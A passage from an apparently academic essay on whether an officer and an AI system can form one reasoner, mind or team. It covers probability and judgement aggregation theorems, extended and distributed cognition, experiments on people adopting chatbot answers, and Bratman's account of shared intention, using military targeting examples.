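| Officer | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Machine | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A single reasoner who starts at 0.50 and learns of the intercept should move to 0.80. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 whether the pair pools before or after updating on the intercept, because multiplying both members' odds by four also multiplies their geometric average by four. With linear pooling, the pair reaches 0.80 if it pools first and then updates, but only 0.72 if the members update separately and then pool.

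If the army's threshold for attacking is 0.75, the order of these two steps decides whether it attacks, even though everyone's beliefs and evidence are the same in either order. Dietrich and List warn that someone who holds information could then steer the outcome by choosing when to release it. Statisticians use the term "external Bayesianity" for the property that prevents this.

The gap arises because the weights stay fixed. Suppose such an intercept turns up for 80 per cent of hostile vehicles and 20 per cent of others. Before it arrived, the officer's beliefs implied a probability of 0.68 that it would, and the machine's implied 0.32, so its arrival is also some evidence that the officer was right. If the pair uses 0.68 and 0.32 as the new weights, the linear pool comes to 0.80 after all. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that pooling and updating need not give the same result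 in either order when members start from different probabilities, and proposes a weaker requirement that linear pooling meets.

Geometric pooling has a drawback that appears when the members divide a possibility more finely, for example by splitting "hostile" into army vehicles and militia vehicles.

| | Army | Militia | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Machine | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
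| Geometric pool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The officer still gives 0.8 to "hostile" and the machine still gives 0.2, but their geometric pool has dropped from 0.50 to 0.44. Whoever draws up the list of possibilities can therefore shift the result. Geometric pooling also handles zeros badly. If either member gives a world a probability of zero, its pooled probability is zero too, however strong the other member's evidence for it. If every world gets a zero from at least one member, the pool is undefined.

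Linear pooling keeps "hostile" at 0.50 however the members subdivide it. When there are more than two worlds, it is the only method that makes each event's pooled probability depend solely on the members' probabilities for that event and also preserves their opinions when they agree on everything. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, adds that if a group uses any other method, there is an alternative set of probabilities that every member expects to be more accurate than the group's.

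*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula has both advantages, although a rule that gives one member all the weight does. It also cites a reply from the statistician Dennis Lindley and others, who held that pooled probabilities are not one individual's beliefs and need not behave as if they were. This reply makes the inconsistency harmless for someone who wants a usable estimate, but it gives up the claim that the officer and the machine have become one reasoner.

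### What the members know

Both kinds of averaging can also waste information. Suppose the officer and the machine each start with a probability of 0.5 for "hostile" and then reach 0.8, the officer from the patrol report and the machine from the video. Either average is 0.8. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds of "hostile" by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when opinions rest on shared information. When opinions rest on private information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities, with an adjustment for what both members knew at the start. An officer who has both read the report and watched the video fits neither case, and multiplying would count the video twice.

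Even when two people agree on a probability, their combined evidence can support a very different one. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, put it back, and tell nobody its colour. Suppose one ball in ten is white. An observer asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 0.1, because the total is even only if the other person also drew one. If both answer 0.1, the average is 0.1, but both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

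If the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out themselves, and both will become certain. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, proved a more general result in 1976. He showed that if two reasoners start from the same probabilities, and their later probabilities are common knowledge between them, the later ones must be equal. Deliberation can therefore succeed when a formula fails. But the officer and the machine rarely start from the same probabilities, and most classifiers cannot respond to her answer.

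The officer can still revise her own probability in response to the machine's. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes this as a kind of pooling in which one individual, called a "supra Bayesian", combines the beliefs. She starts at 0.8 that the vehicle is hostile and treats the machine's 0.2 as evidence. If the machine gives that output four times as often for harmless vehicles as for hostile ones, and its errors are independent of hers, her odds fall from 4 to 1 to even. If the ratio is sixteen to one, her probability falls to 0.2. Her new probability meets every standard of rationality, but it is still her own, and the machine has supplied evidence for it as a thermometer does for a diagnosis. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart found conditions under which this method gives the same answer as geometric pooling, though they call the conditions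 restrictive.

### Adding aims to beliefs

Deciding whether to attack also takes a view of which outcomes are good. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that aims are easy to combine if everyone agrees on the probabilities. In his theorem, the members and the group all maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The group must also respect a version of the Pareto principle, which is that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant. For the officer and the machine,

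$$u_P(x) = a\,u_O(x) + b\,u_M(x) + k$$

for every outcome $x$. If the pair's utilities had any other form, there would be two gambles that both members ranked equally and the pair did not.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, stress how much the theorem depends on its assumption of shared probabilities. Under that assumption, the members of a group disagree only about what they want, but people often want the same thing and disagree about how to get it.

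Suppose now that the machine is a planning program with its own objective function. A vehicle stands on a narrow road, and attacking it may leave a wreck that blocks the road. The officer wants the road blocked to stop an advance, but the logistics staff who wrote the program's objective function want it open for supplies. Leaving the vehicle alone is worth 0 to both.

| | Probability that the wreck blocks the road | Value of attacking if it does | Value of attacking if it does not | Expected value of attacking |
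|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.9 | +1 | -5 | +0.4 |
| Machine | 0.1 | -5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | -2 | -2 | -2.0 |

The officer and the machine both favour attacking, but a reasoner with their average beliefs and average values would refuse. Even if the officer gets 90 per cent of the weight on both beliefs and values, the expected value of attacking is still about -0.46. The pair would have to attack to respect its members' unanimous preference.

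Choosing a better average does not remove the conflict in general. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows that a group that combines its members' beliefs and values separately cannot both respect unanimous preferences and avoid a dictator. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reaches a similar result using Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences among uncertain options. If the members differ enough, and the group must share every strict preference that they all have, only a dictatorship meets the axioms.

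Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that if the two members of a pair have different probabilities, and neither's utilities are a rescaled or reversed version of the other's, then the pair's beliefs and values must both be those of one member. A stronger Pareto principle would also require the pair to side with one member when the other is indifferent. Not even a dictatorship can satisfy that, because the other member's preference would have no effect when the dictator is indifferent.

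The proof takes a few lines. Set the utility of inaction at 0 for everyone. Respect for unanimity implies that the pair's expected utility is a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, so for each outcome $x$ in each state of the world $s$,

$$p_P(s)\,u_P(x) = a\,p_O(s)\,u_O(x) + b\,p_M(s)\,u_M(x).$$

For an outcome that is certain whatever the state, the probabilities drop out and $u_P(x) = a\,u_O(x) + b\,u_M(x)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

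$$a\,u_O(x)\,[p_P(s)-p_O(s)] + b\,u_M(x)\,[p_P(s)-p_M(s)] = 0.$$

Because the two members' utilities are not proportional, the terms cannot cancel for every outcome, so each must be zero. This means that either the pair has the officer's probabilities or her weight $a$ is zero, and either the pair has the machine's probabilities or its weight $b$ is zero. The pair cannot have two different sets of probabilities, so one member's weight is zero.

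A sum of expected utilities gives more weight to the officer's values in states she thinks likely and to the machine's values in states it scores as likely. The pair would then value the same outcome differently depending on the state in which it occurred, which a standard reasoner does not do.

### Votes on linked propositions

Many organisations ask their members for yes-or-no judgements rather than probabilities. Suppose a headquarters lets an officer, a legal adviser and a machine vote on whether a target meets each of the two conditions for lawfulness, effective contribution and definite advantage, and on whether the target is lawful.

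| | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage? | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Machine | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three members is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for a lawful attack and a majority also denies that the attack is lawful. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) traces it to a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges, where a defendant may win or lose depending on whether the judges vote on the elements of the case or on the verdict.

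Suppose that an attack must also meet a third condition, avoiding excessive harm to civilians, and that each of the three members thinks a different condition fails. All three then think the attack is unlawful, but each condition still passes by two votes to one, so a headquarters that votes on the conditions separately would approve the attack.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters are either both accepted or both rejected. No such procedure always yields judgements that are consistent, leave no question open, and include everything that follows from them.

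When a team has only one officer and one machine, a single disagreement can prevent it from settling a question. If they disagree about whether a target is lawful, "the target is lawful" and "the target is not lawful" have one supporter each. A procedure that treats both members equally and both propositions equally must accept both propositions, which is a contradiction, or neither, which leaves the question open.

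List and Pettit describe several ways out, each of which gives up one of the requirements.

| Way out | Result in the example with two conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss until the members' views converge | If the adviser comes to accept the advantage, the majority consistently finds the target lawful | Discussion may not bring the views together |
| Give one member authority | Lawful if the officer has it, unlawful if the adviser or the machine does | The other members have no say |
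| Vote only on the conditions and derive the conclusion | Lawful | The group may approve what most of its members reject |
| Require more than two thirds of the votes | No judgement on any of the three questions | The group often cannot decide |

Members' judgements need not converge completely for the majority's judgements to be consistent. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that it is enough if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgements then match those of the middle member, whose judgements are consistent.

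Using probabilities only partly avoids the dilemma. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the kinds of requirement that lead to linear averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgements. If each "yes" in the example with two conditions counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the averages are two thirds for each condition and one third for the conclusion, which are consistent as probabilities. But if the headquarters turns every figure above one half into a "yes", the contradiction returns. It could avoid this by applying the threshold only to the conclusion, but then it could not tell a later inquiry which condition had failed.

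### Which requirement to give up

Letting one member decide removes every inconsistency because it does not combine the two members' beliefs and values. If the officer's beliefs and values determine the decision, the machine can affect it only through what she learns from the machine. If the machine's determine it, the officer is not needed. Organisations may well choose such an arrangement, but it does not produce a joint decision.

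The case for dropping full respect for unanimity is better. The officer and the machine both favour attacking the vehicle on the road, but for opposite reasons, since each gives a high probability to the outcome that the other scores at -5. If they agreed on the probability that the road is blocked, they could not both favour attacking, because the officer favours it only if that probability is above five sixths and the machine only if it is below one sixth. Gilboa and colleagues use the same values in an example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and denies that it gives anyone else a reason to follow it.

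Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. Under this restriction, the group's beliefs are a linear combination of the members' beliefs, and its values are a linear combination of their values. The average reasoner's refusal to attack is then legitimate. It is also sensible, because an attack would have badly disappointed either the officer or the logistics staff.

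In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin defends a similar division, arguing that people may be sovereign about values but nobody is sovereign about facts. He admits that the division is not clean, because judgements about outcomes contain beliefs. For example, people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they know about radiation. He also notes that whoever does the combining has to know each member's probabilities and utilities separately. A program that outputs only "recommend attack" provides neither.

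Another proposal lets a reasoner hold a set of probabilities instead of exact ones, so that it can reserve judgement when they favour different options, but this does not go far enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines groups that must share their members' unanimous preferences and may not prefer an option unless at least one member does. Such a group can respect everyone's preferences only if all members have the same exact probability for each event, which removes the disagreement that the proposal was meant to handle. More is possible with only the first requirement, and Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, cite a partial positive result from 2016.

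The officer and the logistics staff could also bargain. They might settle on any plan from which both expect to gain, or agree to maximise the sum of their expected utilities. The sum for the attack is +0.8, so they would attack, and this rule would respect every preference they share. But Mongin shows that such a sum leaves the group without definite beliefs. A blocked road and an open road each contribute 0.4 to the total. This could mean a probability of 0.5 for each with a value of 0.8, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with values of 0.5 and 2. The sum therefore doesn't determine how likely the pair thinks it is that the wreck will block the road. The two sides have agreed on a plan, as the parties to a contract do, while keeping their separate beliefs.

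Bargaining and pooling both encourage exaggeration. An officer who assigns a probability of 0.8 but reports 1.0 raises an equal-weight average with the machine's 0.2 from 0.5 to 0.6. Designers can exaggerate a machine's output in the same way. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a proof about groups whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes. The proof shows that any rule that respects unanimity and gives nobody a reason to misreport must leave the choice in each state of the world to a single member.

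### A machine with beliefs but no aims

Conflicts between aims disappear if only the officer has any. The machine then supplies probabilities, and she supplies the values.

This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because a label can depend on its designers' aims. If a classifier labels a vehicle "hostile" whenever its probability of being hostile is above 0.2, the designers have in effect decided that missing a hostile vehicle is four times as bad as a false alarm. The officer may disagree, so she needs the probability itself, because the label doesn't show how close the case was.

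If she gets it, the formal problem is solved, and the pair has one set of probabilities and one set of values. With a single set of values, linear pooling never overrides unanimity, since an option that is better by her values on both sets of probabilities is also better on any average of them. In the case of the blocked road, the machine's probability of 0.1 and hers of 0.9 average to 0.5. By her values, an attack at 0.5 has an expected value of -2, so the pair refuses to attack.

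The officer on her own, however, expects +0.4 and would attack. Whether she still disagrees with the pair depends on who pools the estimates. If she does it herself, because she knows the machine's record and thinks its estimate deserves as much weight as hers, her own estimate becomes 0.5 and she no longer wants to attack, so the disagreement disappears. The single decision is hers, and the machine is an instrument she uses to make it.

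If the army has built the averaging into the system, the refusal serves the officer's values but rests on a probability that is neither her estimate nor the machine's. This is the best candidate for a decision that belongs to neither member alone, though a modest one. Anti-lock brakes also override the driver's foot, using their own measurements to serve the driver's aim of keeping control of the car, and drivers regard them as equipment. Engineers and commanders had also decided beforehand that the officer and the machine deserve equal weight.

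## Extended cognition: whether the machine can be part of a person's thinking

Extended cognition is the thesis that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. When the officer pools the two probabilities herself, she seems to do all the thinking, and the machine only gives her something to think about. If the thesis is true, however, the machine might be more like a part of her memory or eyesight than a thermometer she reads. The thesis is also the best philosophical support for Akata and colleagues' advice to see AI systems as "cognitive prostheses".

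### Tetris and the notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would surely count as part of her thinking. The button and screen do the same work, so excluding them because they are outside her skull seems arbitrary.

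This step relies on what philosophers call the parity principle, under which a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking inside the head. Clark and Chalmers apply the principle to coupled systems, in which the person and the object affect each other and performance drops if the object is removed.

So far the argument covers only processes, and a second example extends it to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument has four premises:

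1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. What makes information a belief is the role it plays in guiding action.
3. The entry in the notebook plays that role for Otto.
4. Whether the information is inside or outside the skull makes no difference in itself.

It follows that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, and that part of this belief was on paper.

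Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. They reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. They also do not think it matters that Otto could lose the notebook, because Inga could lose her memories through drinking or a surgeon's mistake.

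The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Someone who thinks that a belief must be a particular kind of inner state, whatever role it plays, can reject the conclusion without being biased toward what happens inside the skull. The parity principle can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who is sure that looking up an address on a page is not remembering could conclude that looking it up on a similar page inside the brain would not be remembering either.

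### Four conditions

Clark and Chalmers do not want every reference book to count as part of its reader's mind, so they list four features of Otto's case. The notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he endorses it automatically when he finds it. He also consciously endorsed it in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They consider the first three features crucial and leave the fourth open, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

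| | The officer's classifier | A language model she uses every day |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes, if she never judges a vehicle without it | Yes, while the service and the connection work |
| Easy access | Yes, the label appears on her screen | Yes, though rewording a question can change the answer |
| Automatic endorsement | Only if she stops weighing labels against other evidence | Depends on the user and the question |
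| Past endorsement | No, every label is new | No for new answers, yes for notes she has stored in it |

Machines are less reliably available than they seem. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail. An occasional failure does not disqualify a machine from being part of a person's thinking, since Inga's memory is also unavailable to her while she sleeps. But an army that expects the enemy to jam its communications can't count on constant access.

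Otto's notebook meets the condition of past endorsement, but neither machine does. Otto's entry existed before he needed it, whereas the classifier has no label for a vehicle until a drone films it. The officer may have endorsed the classifier after seeing its test results, but that is not the same as having endorsed this label. Dropping the condition would admit both machines, but it would also imply that a person who trusts a language model completely already believes its answers to thousands of questions she has never considered.

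The classifier is therefore a poor candidate for holding the officer's beliefs, but it might still be part of her thinking process, as the button that rotates shapes is for a Tetris player, depending on how she uses it. If she just receives a label, the influence runs only from the classifier to her. If she enlarges the image, runs the classifier again on another frame and changes what she looks for in response, the exchange begins to resemble the way the player repeatedly rotates a shape.

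### Being coupled and being a part

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a process without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and cools, and its bending switches the heating on and off, but only the strip bends. Likewise, a notebook could affect Otto's thinking at every step without being part of it. They add that thinking involves states with a meaning of their own, while ink marks have meaning only because people agree on how to read them.

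Clark replied that no single neuron thinks either. A neuron is part of thinking because of what it contributes to a larger system, and he claims the same for the notebook. This answers the charge of confusing coupling with membership, because the case for Otto depends on the role of the notebook entry and not on mere contact with it. But the objection about meaning remains, because the classifier's output stands for "military truck" by its designers' decision, just as people give ink marks their meaning.

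Robert Rupert accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings when they think, but he denies that the surroundings do any of the thinking. Philosophers call this view embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that its supporters reject the claim that parts of the environment are literally parts of a person's mind. Rupert argues that embedded cognition explains the same behaviour as extended cognition while requiring less change to psychology. He also points to features of human memory that a notebook lacks. For example, people remember words better if they produced them than if they only read them.

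Defenders of the thesis answer that these are quirks of human brains, and that a Martian without them could still remember things. The dispute is then about how detailed a description of memory's role should be. A rough description, such as "stores information and supplies it to guide action", covers the notebook and many other things, while a detailed one covers only brains like ours. Experiments can't determine which description is right, though one may be more useful than the other.

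In the officer's case, embedded cognition is more useful than extended cognition, because investigators of a wrongful attack need to know what label the classifier produced and, separately, how she interpreted it. A defender of extended cognition can also separate the two, as a neurologist distinguishes regions of the brain, but then calling both contributions "her thinking" adds nothing to the explanation.

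### A notebook that writes its own entries

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they gave no definite answer. Software updates make the question pressing, because if the classifier is part of the officer's mind, a company that retrains it overnight changes how she and every other officer who uses it think. Clark and Chalmers accept that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A routine update might then require something like a patient's consent to surgery. Some readers will see this as a reason to control updates more strictly, and others as a reason to doubt the thesis.

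Sharing a language model is less of a problem, since two people could also share a notebook. The harder problem is that, unlike a notebook, a language model composes its answers. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for this, between intention and extension, and uses drawing and writing as examples. Clark thinks the original framework can account for it. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that generative AI can in principle be part of a person's cognition. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the person's own.

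### System 0

A more ambitious proposal starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) adds an artificial layer, System 0, beneath both. It consists of all the AI systems that a person deals with, which sort and shape information before she starts to think about it.

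This draws attention to an influence missing from the labelled-vehicle example. Suppose software ranks 500 video clips and shows the officer the top 20. She can overrule a label on any clip she sees, but she never judges the other 480. Yet if System 0 works by selecting what reaches her, it seems to come before her thinking rather than form part of it. A newspaper editor also chooses what readers think about, and nobody counts the editor as part of their minds. Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, reply that a newspaper sends information one way, while AI systems and their users continually adjust to each other.

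*System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the conditions for Otto's notebook with criteria from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who treats integration as a matter of degree. The criteria include reliability, trust, how far the object is tailored to its user, and transparency. Transparency can mean that a practised user finds the system so easy to operate that she stops noticing it, or that she can see how it works inside. AI systems often do well in the first sense and badly in the second. Without a rule for weighing the criteria, it remains a judgement call whether a person and an AI system form an extended mind.

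In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson said he would prefer the name "System Beta" because these actions happen outside human cognition. Participants in a workshop described in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) worried that dependence on such systems leaves people open to manipulation through developers' design choices.

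Ganapini and colleagues have since focused on the worry that a commercial AI system, unlike Otto's notebook, serves its maker's purposes as well as its user's, for instance by keeping people engaged. They call it "cognitive colonization" when a person takes the system's judgements for her own, but outsiders have set its goals, which she cannot see as she uses it and would reject on reflection. They present this as a theoretical construct that no experiment has yet cleanly isolated.

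The evidence Ganapini and colleagues present shows more clearly that machines influence a person's thinking than that they become part of it. They cite a 2020 study in which habitual users of satellite navigation navigated less well without it. Embedded cognition predicts the same result, as they partly concede when they write that dependence is compatible with ordinary tool use. They give special weight to a 2023 experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, in which people who had made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI system went on making its errors after they lost access to it. But by then the bias was in their own heads. A student can pick up a teacher's mistakes in the same way without the teacher becoming part of the student's mind.

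### Endorsement without checking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people adopt an AI system's answers. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on reasoning problems with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others wrongly. They consulted it on more than half the trials. In the first experiment, compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

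Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each one. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", though following the chatbot was not foolish on average. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, access to the chatbot would improve accuracy as long as its answers were right more than three times in eight. The harm comes from people failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

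Shaw and Nave describe AI as a "System 3" that operates outside the brain but belongs in a revised account of how people think. They say people "surrender" to it when they adopt its answers without checking them. Ganapini and colleagues object that people cannot surrender to part of their own minds. Either the chatbot is a separate source that people defer to, as a patient defers to a doctor, or it is part of their minds and "surrender" is the wrong word. The experiments cannot settle which is true, because adopting an answer without checking it looks the same in both cases.

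That behaviour is also close to the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers require for the notebook to be part of Otto's mind. Shaw and Nave treat the same behaviour as a failure of judgement when the source is a chatbot. Engineers who study the military use of such systems worry about a related habit, automation bias.

The conflict is sharpest when the machine answers the whole question. In the earlier example with 100 vehicles, if the officer endorses every label automatically, the pair does no better than the classifier alone and mislabels the five vehicles that only she would have got right. Her automatic endorsement meets the condition for an extended mind, but it removes the independent judgement that could have made the pair better than the machine.

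Automatic endorsement can still be conditional. Inga doesn't check her memory before every walk, but she would doubt it if she reached 53rd Street and found a car park. The officer could likewise accept labels by default and stop when something conflicts with them. To do this, she needs evidence from another source, such as the patrol report, and enough skill to notice the conflict. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly rely on AI in endoscopy can become worse at diagnosing without it. Clark's call for cognitive hygiene is sound advice, but following it requires people to keep practising skills they are tempted to neglect when they use the machine.

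Automatic endorsement is also less risky when the machine supplies only one well-tested input to a decision. An officer can accept a rangefinder's reading of 110 metres without checking it and still ask whether the vehicle is a lawful target. The thesis of extended cognition fits such inputs best, and they are also the contributions people are least inclined to describe as a partner's.

### When the crew does the computing

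In extended cognition, one person remains the thinker. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied groups in which it is hard to identify a single thinker. On the bridge of a US Navy ship near land, two sailors sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. Another wrote the bearings in a log, and a navigator drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. Nobody worked out the position alone, and the sailors who took the bearings did not need to know how to plot them.

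Hutchins found something similar in an airliner cockpit. Before landing, the pilots use printed cards to look up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight, and set small markers around the speed dial. They can then compare the needle with the markers instead of remembering numbers. Hutchins held that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and he called the general approach distributed cognition.

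*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes the difference between extended and distributed cognition as one of levels. Extended cognition concerns when an outside resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, whereas distributed cognition concerns how people, objects and practices coordinate the work. For distributed cognition, it is enough that information passes from one person or object to the next and changes form along the way, even if nobody trusts a resource such as a chart or automatically endorses it.

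By this standard, the officer, the classifier and the clerk who compares their lists already form a system that computes labels. The standard is useful for tracing errors that arise between the members, such as a delay or a misread entry. But it is so easy to meet that meeting it cannot show that the officer and the classifier share a mind. Whether a crew is also an agent is a separate question.

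Recent writers fall at different points between the single thinker and the crew. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, stays close to the single thinker but applies the idea of extension to action instead of belief. He holds that AI is a relationship through which people extend their purposes, rather than a subject or a mere tool. The purposes remain human, but they are not only the user's. Neural networks learn from texts and images made by many people, and Noller argues that this material carries those people's intentions and prejudices. An officer who acts through such a system would extend her own agency with other people's purposes mixed in, which makes it less clear whose agency the system extends.

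*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) is closer to Hutchins's view. It models a group as a network of people and AI systems, and defines the group's collective cognition as its capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal it was assembled for. This capacity depends on who is connected to whom as well as on how able each member is. In human groups, dense connections help with easy problems because good solutions spread fast. Sparser groups often do better on hard problems because different ideas persist for longer. Hemmatian and colleagues ask which of these findings apply to mixed groups, and offer conjectures to test where the answer is unknown. Their approach treats the members as distinct, so researchers can change one connection and measure the effect.

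Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond cyborgs*, move furthest from the idea of a single thinker. They coin the word "cybork", from "cyborg" and "work", for the joint activity of people and machines, and locate intelligence in shared practices. They treat "person" and "device" as convenient labels for points in a continuous flow of action, rather than as separate things that exist before they interact. This view is a useful correction for designers who study a device apart from the work it is meant to serve. Taken literally, though, it rules out the comparison on which hybrid intelligence rests, because a pair can do better than the human alone and the machine alone only if each has a performance of its own to measure.

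### A larger human mind

Clark and Chalmers describe Otto himself as an extended system, made up of a living body and outside resources. The belief about 53rd Street is his. The notebook has no beliefs, and there is no additional thinker composed of Otto and the notebook. Similarly, if the thesis is true and the officer's work with the classifier meets every condition, her mind would extend to include the classifier, and the decision about the vehicle would be hers.

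The same is true if the outside resource has a mind of its own. Clark and Chalmers allow that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. The waiter remains a separate person, and the two do not form a joint mind. A machine with aims could store or produce some of the officer's thoughts in the same way.

A person might also be part of a machine's cognition, as *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* discusses. If a program asks the officer to identify blurred images and uses her answers to pursue its own objective, she has the same role as the notebook. The larger system would then be a machine with a human component. Whether a person or a machine is extended, one existing system grows, and the term "hybrid" describes what it consists of.

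A larger mind is not necessarily a better one. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, but he goes to the wrong address because of it.

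## Team membership: whether a machine can be a teammate, and who leads

A machine that is not part of the officer's mind might still be her teammate, as a sergeant on patrol with her would be. But people can work on the same job without being a team. Two strangers who each phone for an ambulance after a crash are helping the driver separately. If they then lift the wreckage off him together, they are briefly a team. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference, and their answers can be used to test whether a machine can be a teammate. Who leads is a separate question, because software can direct people without being anyone's teammate.

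### Shared intention and joint commitment

In *Shared Intention* (1993) and the later book *Shared Agency* (2014), the American philosopher Michael Bratman builds joint action out of the plans of individuals. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house, roughly, when these conditions hold:

1. Each intends that they paint the house together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too, and through plans that mesh.
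3. Each adjusts to what the other intends and does.
4. All of this is common knowledge, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The two painters can have different reasons, and one may paint for money and the other for pleasure. But their plans do not mesh if one insists on painting everything red and the other insists on blue.

Suppose the officer wants to find out who is using the warehouse. She could work with a sergeant, the classifier, or a planning program that directs a drone and can change its route.

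| Condition | Sergeant | Classifier | Planning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends that they do it together | Yes | No, it only labels images | Perhaps, if a stored goal that steers its plans counts as an intention |
| Plans that mesh | Yes | No, it has no plans | Yes, if it can take in her plan and change its own |
| Adjusts to the other | Yes | No | Partly, within limits set by its design |
| Common knowledge | Yes | No | Doubtful on both sides |

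Bratman's account accommodates machines more easily than it appears to, because he defines an intention by its role in planning rather than by how it feels to have one. In 1988 he helped sketch a design for computer programs based on the same theory. The officer may want the drone to stay high so that nobody hears it, while the program's route takes it low for a clearer picture. If the program finds a new route after she enters her constraint, it is meshing its plan with hers.

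Still, the officer doesn't depend on the program as she depends on the sergeant. Bratman excludes cases in which one party forces the other along, as when a gangster takes a rival to New York in the boot of his car and the rival's intention plays no part in the trip. The officer needs the sergeant to intend the search, but she needs only access to the program's settings if she can overwrite its goal whenever she dislikes its plan.

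Common knowledge can fail on the human side too. The officer who wanted the road blocked might not have known that the program's objective favoured an open one, and the two could work together for weeks towards opposite goals. Some philosophers think requiring common knowledge is too strict, because small children play together without such elaborate knowledge of one another's minds. Relaxing this condition would bring the planning program closer to being a teammate, but the classifier would still fail the other conditions.

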